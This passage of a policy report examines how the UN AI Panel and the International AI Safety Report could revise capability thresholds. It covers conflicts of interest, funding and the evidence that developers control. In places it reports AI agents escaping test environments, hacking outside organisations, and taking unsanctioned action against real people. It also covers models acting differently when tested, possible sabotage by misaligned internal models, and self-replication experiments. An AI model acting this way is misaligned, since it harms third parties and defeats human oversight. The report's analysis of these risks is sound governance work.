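Developers know things that would be useful to a panel, such as how quickly training is becoming more efficient and what their unreleased models can do. But employees who serve in a personal capacity usually cannot share their employer's secrets. None of the six works for OpenAI or Anthropic, and some don't work closely with the training of frontier models. Tadesse, for example, runs a laboratory in Kenya that applies AI to global problems. The Panel may therefore be taking on conflicts of interest without gaining much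 of the developers' knowledge.

The Safety Report's arrangement suits thresholds better. Its list of writers includes nobody from a major AI developer, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition. They could correct mistakes without having a say in the final text. A panel that used this arrangement to set a threshold should also publish the companies' comments and its replies, so that outsiders could see whether the threshold had changed and why.

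The UN Panel already has its six members, but it could ask them to explain the evidence and then leave the room while the others agree on a number. The IPCC makes a similar distinction between helping and deciding. A list from the IPCC (2024) shows that it invited an expert from the oil company Saudi Aramco, among others, to help plan its seventh assessment. Authors, however, have to meet its conflict-of-interest rules.

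### One scientist at the head of two bodies

Since March 2026, Bengio has led both the Safety Report and the UN Panel, which he co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the Safety Report and members of the Panel. Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, says several people from its community contributed to the Panel's preliminary report.

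The overlap has helped both bodies. The Panel finished its preliminary report within about three months of its first meeting, partly because it could draw on the Safety Report. The Safety Report narrowed its 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI, which left broader subjects to the Panel. Bengio does not work for any of the large AI companies, and the Panel's members elected him.

But agreement between the two bodies is now weaker evidence. If both found that 10^25 no longer identified the most advanced models, governments might treat these as independent opinions, although the same man had led both bodies and the Panel had relied on the Safety Report. Discrediting him would also damage both bodies.

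Bengio has already supported a revision of the EU's threshold. Under the IPCC's definitions, this is a bias rather than a conflict of interest, so the remedy is a balanced panel. Tucker and colleagues doubt that the Panel is balanced enough. They argue that its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some of its most prominent members, and that it has not explained how it chose its priorities. A modest step would be for Ressa to preside alone whenever the Panel weighs a finding from the Safety Report.

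### Money and staff

The resolution gave the UN Panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to support the Panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, including from the private sector. The UN must make these contributions public. A journalist asked Guterres how an organisation that was running out of money could manage this, and he replied that there would be many ways to find funding.

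The preliminary report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without them. Tucker and colleagues object that it doesn't disclose the amounts donated or any conditions attached. They would prefer a pooled fund, so that nobody could trace a particular output to a particular donor. The resolution would allow an AI developer to donate, which could harm the Panel's standing more than having one of the developer's employees among its 40 members.

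The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies helped review the candidates and now coordinates the Panel's secretariat. Oweke writes that member states had not wanted to give this office the secretariat and had hoped to draw on the wider UN system. Tucker and colleagues add that the office has its own policy mandate. As safeguards, the UN cannot approve or change the findings, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content.

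The Safety Report depends more on one government. Britain commissioned Bengio to produce it and agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries choose a long-term international host, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). Staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's own institute, now share the secretariat's work. These arrangements need not affect the findings, but a government that disliked a proposed threshold could point out that British officials and the chair's institute helped produce the report.

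Older bodies also have to look for money. In January 2026 the OPCW asked for voluntary contributions to its board's trust fund. On the IPCC's disclosure form, authors are asked to state which organisation pays for their travel.

### How capture or poor representation would show

Anyone who captured a panel would be unlikely to admit it, so governments would have to look for signs in the panel's work. The most obvious would be a threshold that suited one company's plans, such as one just above the size of the model a member's employer was about to train. It would also be suspicious if the panel dropped the strictest of several aims without giving a reason, or if members divided according to who employed them.

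Industry can also influence a panel through the evidence the panel uses, even if none of its members come from industry. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN Panel warns about developers assessing their own models but bases many of its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or groups close to them.

Counting members by nationality alone can hide poor representation. Carbon Brief's *IPCC's seventh assessment has record high representation from global south* finds that half the authors are citizens of countries in the global south, but only 42% work at institutions there. The UN Panel has a similar gap. Only two members are American, but at least five others have posts at American universities or companies. The members from Senegal and Latvia both teach at Princeton, and the member from Nigeria works in Canada. Such members may understand their home countries well, but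 they do not face the same practical limits as a regulator there.

If few of a panel's members come from countries that cannot test the most capable models themselves, the panel might propose a capability threshold that only a handful of governments could apply.

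## What evidence a proposal needs and who holds it

To show that a threshold is in the wrong place, a panel needs evidence of what models can do. Developers hold most of this evidence and largely decide what to publish and when.

| Capability data | Who holds it | Is it public? | How late does it appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | The developer, and the European Commission for models it has been notified of | Often not, so outsiders estimate it | Weeks or months after release, or never |
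| Results of dangerous-capability tests | The developer, and sometimes a government institute or outside tester | Mostly as summaries | Often on the day of release |
| How hard testers tried to draw a capability out | The developer | In part | With the results, or in a later review |
| Results for unreleased models | The developer | Rarely | Months after the company starts using the model, if at all |
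| Usage records | The developer, but nobody collects them for models that people download and run themselves | Selected cases | Usually months |
| Incidents | Developers, victims and some regulators | In part | From days to more than a year |

### Training computation

Nobody can sensibly revise a compute threshold without knowing how much computation was used to train existing models. For a language model, the usual estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. Alibaba published both numbers for Qwen-2.5 72B, so the estimate is 6 × 72.7 billion × 18 trillion, or 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold.

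Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish either number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars outside experts who review the company's risk reports from disclosing proprietary details such as a model's "architecture, cost, or size". A reviewer could therefore know that a threshold was badly placed but be unable to give a panel the figure that proved it. Repeating the training to find out would cost too much. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and it has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

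### Tests, and how hard the testers tried

Capability thresholds depend mainly on test results. In biology, developers use automated question sets, red teaming and uplift trials. In red teaming, experts probe what help they can get from a model. Uplift trials measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model.

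A low score can mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task on 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but one who tries fifty times has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success. A patient criminal who can recognise a correct answer gets the same benefit. In the October 2024 entry of its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out capabilities, including taking the best of several attempts and letting the model reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

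Anthropic's testers were more thorough by April 2026. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, Anthropic gave the model search tools, used versions without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and rewrote prompts after studying failures. For automated tests, it reported the highest score from several versions. It ran the slower tests with human experts on an earlier version, which it judged comparable. It also left out biological tests on which an older model had already scored close to the maximum. Leaving them out was reasonable for judging one model, but a panel that wanted to follow the same test over several years would have no new score to compare with earlier ones.

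Because models often recognise tests, a reassuring result may also show only how they behave under observation.

Outsiders also do some testing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on the same simulated attack, which takes 32 steps to break through a company's network. The UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. OpenAI classified its model as having crossed its "High" threshold for cyberattacks and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold, so the stronger result triggered nothing under it. A panel could use these results because the test was the same and the companies' rules clearly differed, but it will seldom have two results this comparable.

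### Unreleased models

Even complete data on released models would omit the systems that companies use only internally. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. A company may use such a system for months before outsiders can test it, and may never release it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an unreleased system, "Model 2", from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, scoring about 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's own capability index, with wide error bars. It had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. A panel that had collected every published system card that month would not have learned about it from them.

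When a panel needs evidence depends on what the threshold controls. If duties begin when a company sells a model, the panel can wait for the release. An agreement to forgo certain systems would have to apply to training, because by release the party would already have built the system. Some risks also arise before release. According to Anthropic's policy, sabotage by a misaligned model is most likely in the near term from AI systems used inside AI companies, because these systems could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

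Outside review adds a further delay. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI doing AI research. By the time of METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. METR also thought that the staff survey Anthropic had cited offered "little evidence about the level of overall risk". Its objections included the sample size and the framing of the questions.

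### Usage and incidents

Usage records show what people attempt with a model, which no laboratory test can show. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The physician Céline Gounder's main complaint in *Anthropic report* (2026) is that the company acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist.

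Five cases are useful as warnings but do not give a rate. To decide whether a threshold for biological help is too high, a panel would want to know how many people asked for such help, how many of them the company's filters missed, and whether the model told them anything they could not have found elsewhere. Only the company could answer the first question, and perhaps nobody could answer the second. For models that people download, even the developer lacks the records. The UN Panel notes in its July 2026 report that developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy.

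Incidents are slightly easier to study, because victims and journalists can report them. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases, and the EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents. But Bengio and colleagues find too little incident reporting to judge how well companies' precautions work. Failures can also emerge late. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for chats with its contractors, 133 million of them according to The Next Web. The company disclosed this in the August report, four months after the gap closed. A panel that examined the safeguards in early 2026 would have assumed that they covered these chats.

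### What the panels say about their dependence

Both AI panels acknowledge how much they rely on developers. The UN Panel observes that developers define their own risk thresholds, without standard tests or outside verification. The law requires some disclosures, it says, but government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". It concludes that without independent assessment of the kind that drugs and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel also depends on what developers choose to share.

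Bengio and colleagues call the same problem "information asymmetries". Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this secret. The Safety Report accepts that companies have legitimate reasons for some of the secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but adds that it can also hide bad practice.

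Missing data contributes to what both panels call the evidence dilemma, in which AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Governments could respond by setting a provisional threshold and correcting it later, but the correction needs evidence too. If that evidence arrives two years late, the provisional threshold will stay in force two years longer than it should.

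The other two bodies can get their evidence more easily. The IPCC works mostly from open literature, and the first part of its sixth assessment alone drew on more than 14,000 publications. Universities and public agencies measure temperatures, ice and carbon dioxide, publish the results and check one another's work. An oil company may know things about its own emissions that the IPCC does not, but it cannot stop others from measuring ocean temperatures.

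The OPCW is the closer comparison because it deals with secretive states and private factories. Its advantage is that member states are legally required to submit declarations on listed chemicals every year, within 90 days of the year's end. Confidentiality rules limit who sees the declarations, and a state may leave things out, but the organisation knows what it should have received and can ask for the rest. Neither AI panel has a similar right to information. In June 2026, Anthropic itself proposed in its Advanced AI Framework that governments require developers to disclose test results, risks and incidents (Anthropic, 2026).

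Developers also set most of the thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) finds that most thresholds for AI-enabled cyberattacks appear in companies' own safety frameworks, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes company thresholds in general as largely qualitative or based on capability. A panel that wanted to propose a common threshold would therefore have to work out what each company's threshold meant before comparing the companies' data.

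### A company rewrites its own threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons covered any model able to "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use weapons with damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" this model and many others already gave such help, because they made the relevant people more productive in general. It said this reading did not match the risks the policy was about, and that it would probably revise the wording.

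Anthropic had meant the threshold to describe a major step change, like having a world-leading expert constantly available, and it judged that the model fell short. More than a dozen experts had rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic had decided that ratings of 4 from at least a third of them, and no fewer than three, would suggest that a model might have reached the threshold. No expert gave a 4, and the median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. In a separate trial, people with doctorates in biology used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical flaws.

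The new wording took effect on 26 May. It covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. The model would have to let a well-resourced team do what the team could otherwise do only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". The company presented it as a clarification, not a substantive revision, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

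This reason is fair but limited. A threshold that many models have already crossed no longer identifies the dangerous ones, and the April tests had measured something close to the new wording before Anthropic adopted it. The revision made one part stricter, since the weapons now need only be capable of harm "comparable to or worse than" that of COVID-19, but it narrowed the capability part. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this part covers only whether a model replaces scarce experts and ignores other ways a model could help. A model that made fifty competent teams twice as fast, without replacing any leading specialist, would cross the old threshold on a literal reading but probably not the new one.

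Anterola and colleagues, one of whom works at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, published their criticism in July but discuss the wording Anthropic used before its May revision. They argue that companies have written thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic's policy had stopped naming in advance the tests that would show a model had crossed the threshold, which left the decision to be made in each system card. The company, they write, "does not appear to take the checkbox wording literally". The May revision addresses the complaint about vague wording better than the one about tests. In the July version of the policy, Anthropic still says it cannot give highly specific advance detail on which evaluations will settle the matter.

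The verdict had less practical effect than the argument over wording might suggest. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* notes that with its next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic again found that the higher threshold had not been reached but introduced protective measures related to it anyway. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of a later verdict, agrees that this model probably did not meet the threshold either, but warns that such shallow testing will not be enough for more powerful models.

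The difficulty for a panel is that one company wrote the threshold, designed the test, chose the pass mark, judged the result and then changed the wording. The company may have done all of this in good faith, but a panel still could not treat "no model has crossed the threshold" as the same finding in April and in June. It would need the underlying results to apply both wordings to the same model. Anthropic published enough about Mythos Preview for a rough attempt at this, and the awkward concession is public only because the company chose to publish it.

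### Opposite verdicts on the same models

More openness would not settle every dispute. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, had crossed a red line by copying themselves. Given suitable software tools and told to replicate, the Llama model produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials and the Qwen model in 90%. In 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory examined self-replication in the same models and concluded that they had not crossed the red line.

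Anyone can download both models, so neither laboratory needed a developer's cooperation. The results most likely disagree because the teams differed in the tools and instructions they gave the models and in what they counted as crossing the line. That last difference matters a great deal because the red line that scientists proposed in 2024 covers only copying without human approval, and the Fudan researchers had told the models to copy themselves. Their experiment therefore shows that the models could make copies, but it is little evidence of whether they would do so unasked.

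If two laboratories reported conflicting results, a panel could resolve the conflict by having a third laboratory run both tests on both models. For a closed model, the panel would first need the developer's permission, and it might never learn that two teams inside the company had disagreed.

### Where the measurements run out

Sometimes the evidence a panel needs does not exist. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The UN Panel cites a finding that time horizons have been doubling every four to seven months for certain software tasks. But METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A test needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and METR has few tasks long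 enough that the best models fail them.

Suppose states agreed to forgo AI agents able to do 40 hours' worth of software development, a full working week. At the rate the UN Panel cites, models would go from 16 hours to 40 in roughly five to nine months. During that time METR could say with some confidence that a model had passed 16 hours, but not whether it was at 25 or 60. A panel could use these data to defend a threshold of 8 hours but not one of 40, and it might be tempted to propose a lower threshold than states needed because it could measure it.

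Other tests have the same problem. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In biology, Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate a common threshold and concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number. Most existing tests cover the knowledge needed in the early stages of making a weapon. There are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with the later, more physical stages, so the panel would still lack the evidence it needed even if a developer published everything it had.

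### Which way selective data would push a proposal

Gaps in the evidence probably make models look too safe more often than too dangerous. Suppose governments ask a panel for the lowest amount of training computation at which a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Three models can do so, and their training took 2 × 10^25, 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The developers of the two smaller models tested them without search tools and published reassuring results. The panel would see only one dangerous model and propose a threshold of 10^26 operations, which would exempt the other two.

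Weak testing, undisclosed incidents and missing data on internal models all tend to make a panel propose a threshold that is too high, and so too lenient. Delay does too if developers learn to get the same capability from less computation, because a panel that works from last year's models will overestimate how much computation a dangerous model needs.

The existing thresholds determine which data governments collect. The Commission can expect a fairly full list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, because companies have to notify it, but it has no such list of models just below the threshold. Evidence that the threshold covers too many harmless models will therefore accumulate through notifications, while somebody has to look for evidence that it misses dangerous ones.

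Some selective data make a model look more dangerous than it is. A company may exaggerate what its model can do to impress customers. Reports of misuse describe alarming cases and leave out millions of harmless conversations. A precaution can also be mistaken for proof of danger. Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not clearly rule out the danger, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questioned whether Anthropic's tests supported the decision. A panel that counted Opus 4 as a model known to be dangerous would set the threshold too low.

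If a threshold is meant to cover only the most advanced models, a panel that does not know about larger models companies have not yet released will set it too low and cover models that are no longer among the most advanced.

A threshold meant to prevent serious harm is more likely to be too lenient than too strict, since most people will read a missing result as a sign that nothing is wrong. Selective data would also treat companies unequally. Anthropic supplies most of the examples here largely because it publishes more than the law requires, and a panel that relied only on published evidence could easily conclude that the most candid developer had the most dangerous models. Other developers would then have another reason to publish less.

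## Getting capability data from AI developers

Capability data could reach a panel in five ways. Developers can publish it, laws can require them to disclose it, government institutes can test the models, outside evaluators can work inside the companies, and independent researchers can estimate what has not been disclosed. Developers have some control over all of these except the estimates.

| Route | Who sees the full data | Who can redact | What a panel may receive | How failure shows |
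|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own reports | The developer | The developer | The published version | An outsider who has read a fuller version points out the difference |
| Legal duties | The regulator, for what it has asked about | The developer, in what it publishes | Usually only what becomes public | Late or incomplete answers, then an investigation |
| Government testing | The testers and often the developer | Depends on their agreement | Published results | A model is missing from the results |
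| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, within an agreed scope | The developer | Published conclusions | A notice of redactions, or a late report |
| Independent estimates | Nobody outside the developer | Nobody | Everything | The developer later publishes a different figure |

### What developers choose to publish

Developers' own reports are the easiest source for a panel to use, because anyone may quote them. But readers cannot tell what a company has left out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was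 "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

The public sentence was not false. But suppose a threshold applied to any developer whose research had become twice as fast because of AI. A panel that had only the public version would have placed Anthropic below the threshold, when the private version would have led it to call the question open.

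METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show that a panel with only the published text would find it much harder to spot a weak argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. For that review, METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier review, of a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents and written answers and let it interview key employees. METR had this access because Anthropic invited it.

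### What the law can compel

Laws can require developers to share information rather than invite them to. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise know almost nothing about. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must then describe and explain the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

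Neither law prescribes particular tests, and California exempts the incident reports and internal-risk summaries from its public records law. A panel could therefore know that the state held a relevant summary but be unable to read it. A later government can also abolish a reporting duty, as the US government did in 2025 when it revoked an order that required developers to report models trained above a set amount of computation (Bello, 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*).

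The EU has the strongest powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model, and the EU scientific panel can ask the Commission to do so. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that can include the source code. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company risks a fine just for refusing a request for information. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

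Before these powers began in August 2026, the Commission had to rely on developers' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. At the same time, EU institutions were pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos. IAPP reports that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic later offered the agency access, according to Agence Europe. A panel working that spring would have learned about one company's model earlier than the other's, for reasons unrelated to which was more dangerous.

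### The Commission's first requests

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it sent questions about safety and transparency to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It then turned to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (The Next Web, 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*).

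The Commission asked more questions in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The EU scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Each panel member has signed a confidentiality declaration, which should make it easier for the Commission to show them the replies, but the Commission has announced only that they helped with the questions.

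In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. If that defence succeeds, the EU's powers could be weakest before release, when an agreement to forgo certain systems would most depend on the data.

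So far the requests show that a regulator can reject a voluntary answer and demand a better one. They have not produced evidence about where to set the threshold of 10^25 operations, since the known questions concern escapes and safeguards. The power to make these requests is also mainly for checking compliance with the Act, so a company might challenge a request whose only purpose was to help revise a threshold.

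The Commission has few people to check the answers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, or about one for each company that received the August requests. Fortune (2026) reported plans to add 38 people to the AI Office. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results, the two kinds of data a panel would need most.

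The Commission cannot freely share what it learns, because Article 78 obliges it to protect confidential information. It may exchange such information with regulators in other countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement, but the UN Panel and the Safety Report are not regulators.

### Tests by government institutes

A government institute can test a model itself instead of relying on the developer's account. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports such a test of two OpenAI models. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network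 on Its Own?* (2026) points out that there was also no security team watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models a head start.

The institute says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyberattacks, the level above the "High" threshold that GPT-5.5 had crossed. The test result is much better evidence for a panel than the rating alone, because the institute designed the network and published the conditions. Because the test was run without safeguards, it is the right one for a threshold if governments are worried about thieves who steal a model and remove its safeguards, but it overstates the danger from customers of the public version.

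The institute still needs the developers' cooperation. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations", and it could not have switched off a closed model's safeguards without OpenAI's help. It expects to test other companies' frontier models, but a panel cannot yet compare them on Zero Energy. If a developer declined to take part, outsiders would see only that its model was missing from the results, which could also happen for innocent reasons.

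A panel would not need permission to commission tests on models that anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing such models would therefore show the panel roughly what closed models could do half a year before. That might be enough to show that a threshold was too high, but not how far today's best models had passed it.

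### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions.

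In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved estimated a speed-up of about twofold on well-specified tasks.

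A panel could cite that judgement but could not check it. Asking another group to look at the same published evidence would not settle the matter either, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Still, it helps readers to know that evidence is missing, and METR's right to say so burdens the company very little. METR (2026) had already gone further in its review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, where it read the full text and publicly assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them.

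*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements OpenAI reached with four assessors in November 2026. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, which builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Several assessors bring more kinds of expertise than one would, and OpenAI would find it harder to influence them all. But because each scope is narrower, a fact relevant to a threshold might fall outside all four. A delay could also do as much harm as a redaction if governments had to decide on a new threshold before the report came out.

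*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison with bank supervisors. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The terms, which came out a month after Gyges wrote, let METR publish without a veto, and this answers part of his complaint. His point about revocation still holds, because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Evaluators who could lose their access might hesitate to tell a panel that a threshold favourable to their host was too high, even if they never altered a finding.

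### Estimates from outside

Outsiders can estimate training computation without the developer's permission. One method is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the share of top speed the chips reached in practice. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% of top speed. If outsiders knew only that the run had lasted between 60 and 120 days at 30% to 50% of top speed, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^26 to 5.2 × 10^26. They could say with confidence that training took more than 10^26 operations, but not whether it took more than 3 × 10^26.

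Epoch AI inferred some models' computation from their test scores, but this method is no more precise. Its average error was a factor of 2.2, and some errors will be larger.

Errors in compute estimates matter less when a panel is counting models than when it is judging a single one. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out, and a model trained with 50 times the threshold amount of compute will be classified correctly even if the estimate is badly wrong. Estimates are therefore good enough to show that a compute threshold now covers many models. But they are poor evidence for choosing between thresholds of 10^26 and 2 × 10^26, and they are no help with models that developers have not disclosed.

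### How chemical inspectors handle secrets

The OPCW has long had to use information that companies do not want their competitors to see. Under the Confidentiality Annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, states mark the information they consider confidential, and the organisation's staff may see it only if they need it for their work. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. During an inspection, a state may protect secrets if it still demonstrates compliance.

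OPCW inspectors' reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. If necessary, the OPCW's secretariat must put those facts into a less sensitive form before sharing them with anyone besides the inspected state. Other member states still routinely receive the data they need to be sure that everyone is complying, but the public sees much less. An inspector might therefore learn how a factory makes a product, while other governments learn only that the factory's declaration was accurate.

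This arrangement separates the people who see the confidential information from the people who use the conclusion. AI evaluators already do something similar, but a company can stop METR from publishing evidence. A chemical company cannot decide on its own what the OPCW tells other member states, because its government has accepted the rules by treaty. The Convention gives access to the OPCW's inspectors but gives the Scientific Advisory Board no separate right to inspect factories, so the scientists who advise on the schedules also depend on others for confidential facts.

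### Two panels that cannot ask

The UN Panel and the Safety Report synthesise existing research, so in practice they can use only what these routes make public. They can ask developers for more, but developers don't have to reply. Some people involved are quite close to the data, such as the staff from the UK institute who help run the Safety Report's secretariat. But a scientist who knew a confidential result could hardly include it in a report whose readers expect to be able to check the sources.

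A right to demand everything would solve this, but developers have three serious reasons to object.

Developers' first concern is security. Each additional person with access to a model or its internal records is another possible source of leaks, and outside testing can go wrong. The AI Security Institute disclosed that during one of its routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. It has since changed its security arrangements and says more work remains. These risks are a strong argument against letting dozens of panel members handle unreleased models, but a much weaker one against letting two people read a table of results at the company's office.

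Trade secrets are harder to handle. Anthropic cites information about computation and training as an example of commercially sensitive material, and it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That could be a safety reason as well as a commercial one, because rivals who learned a faster method might build dangerous models sooner. But the same reason would justify hiding almost any strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, which a panel would need for a threshold on that capability. A company that decides alone which evidence to withhold for this reason also has a conflict of interest. The OPCW deals with confidential evidence by showing it to people who are bound to secrecy and report only their conclusion.

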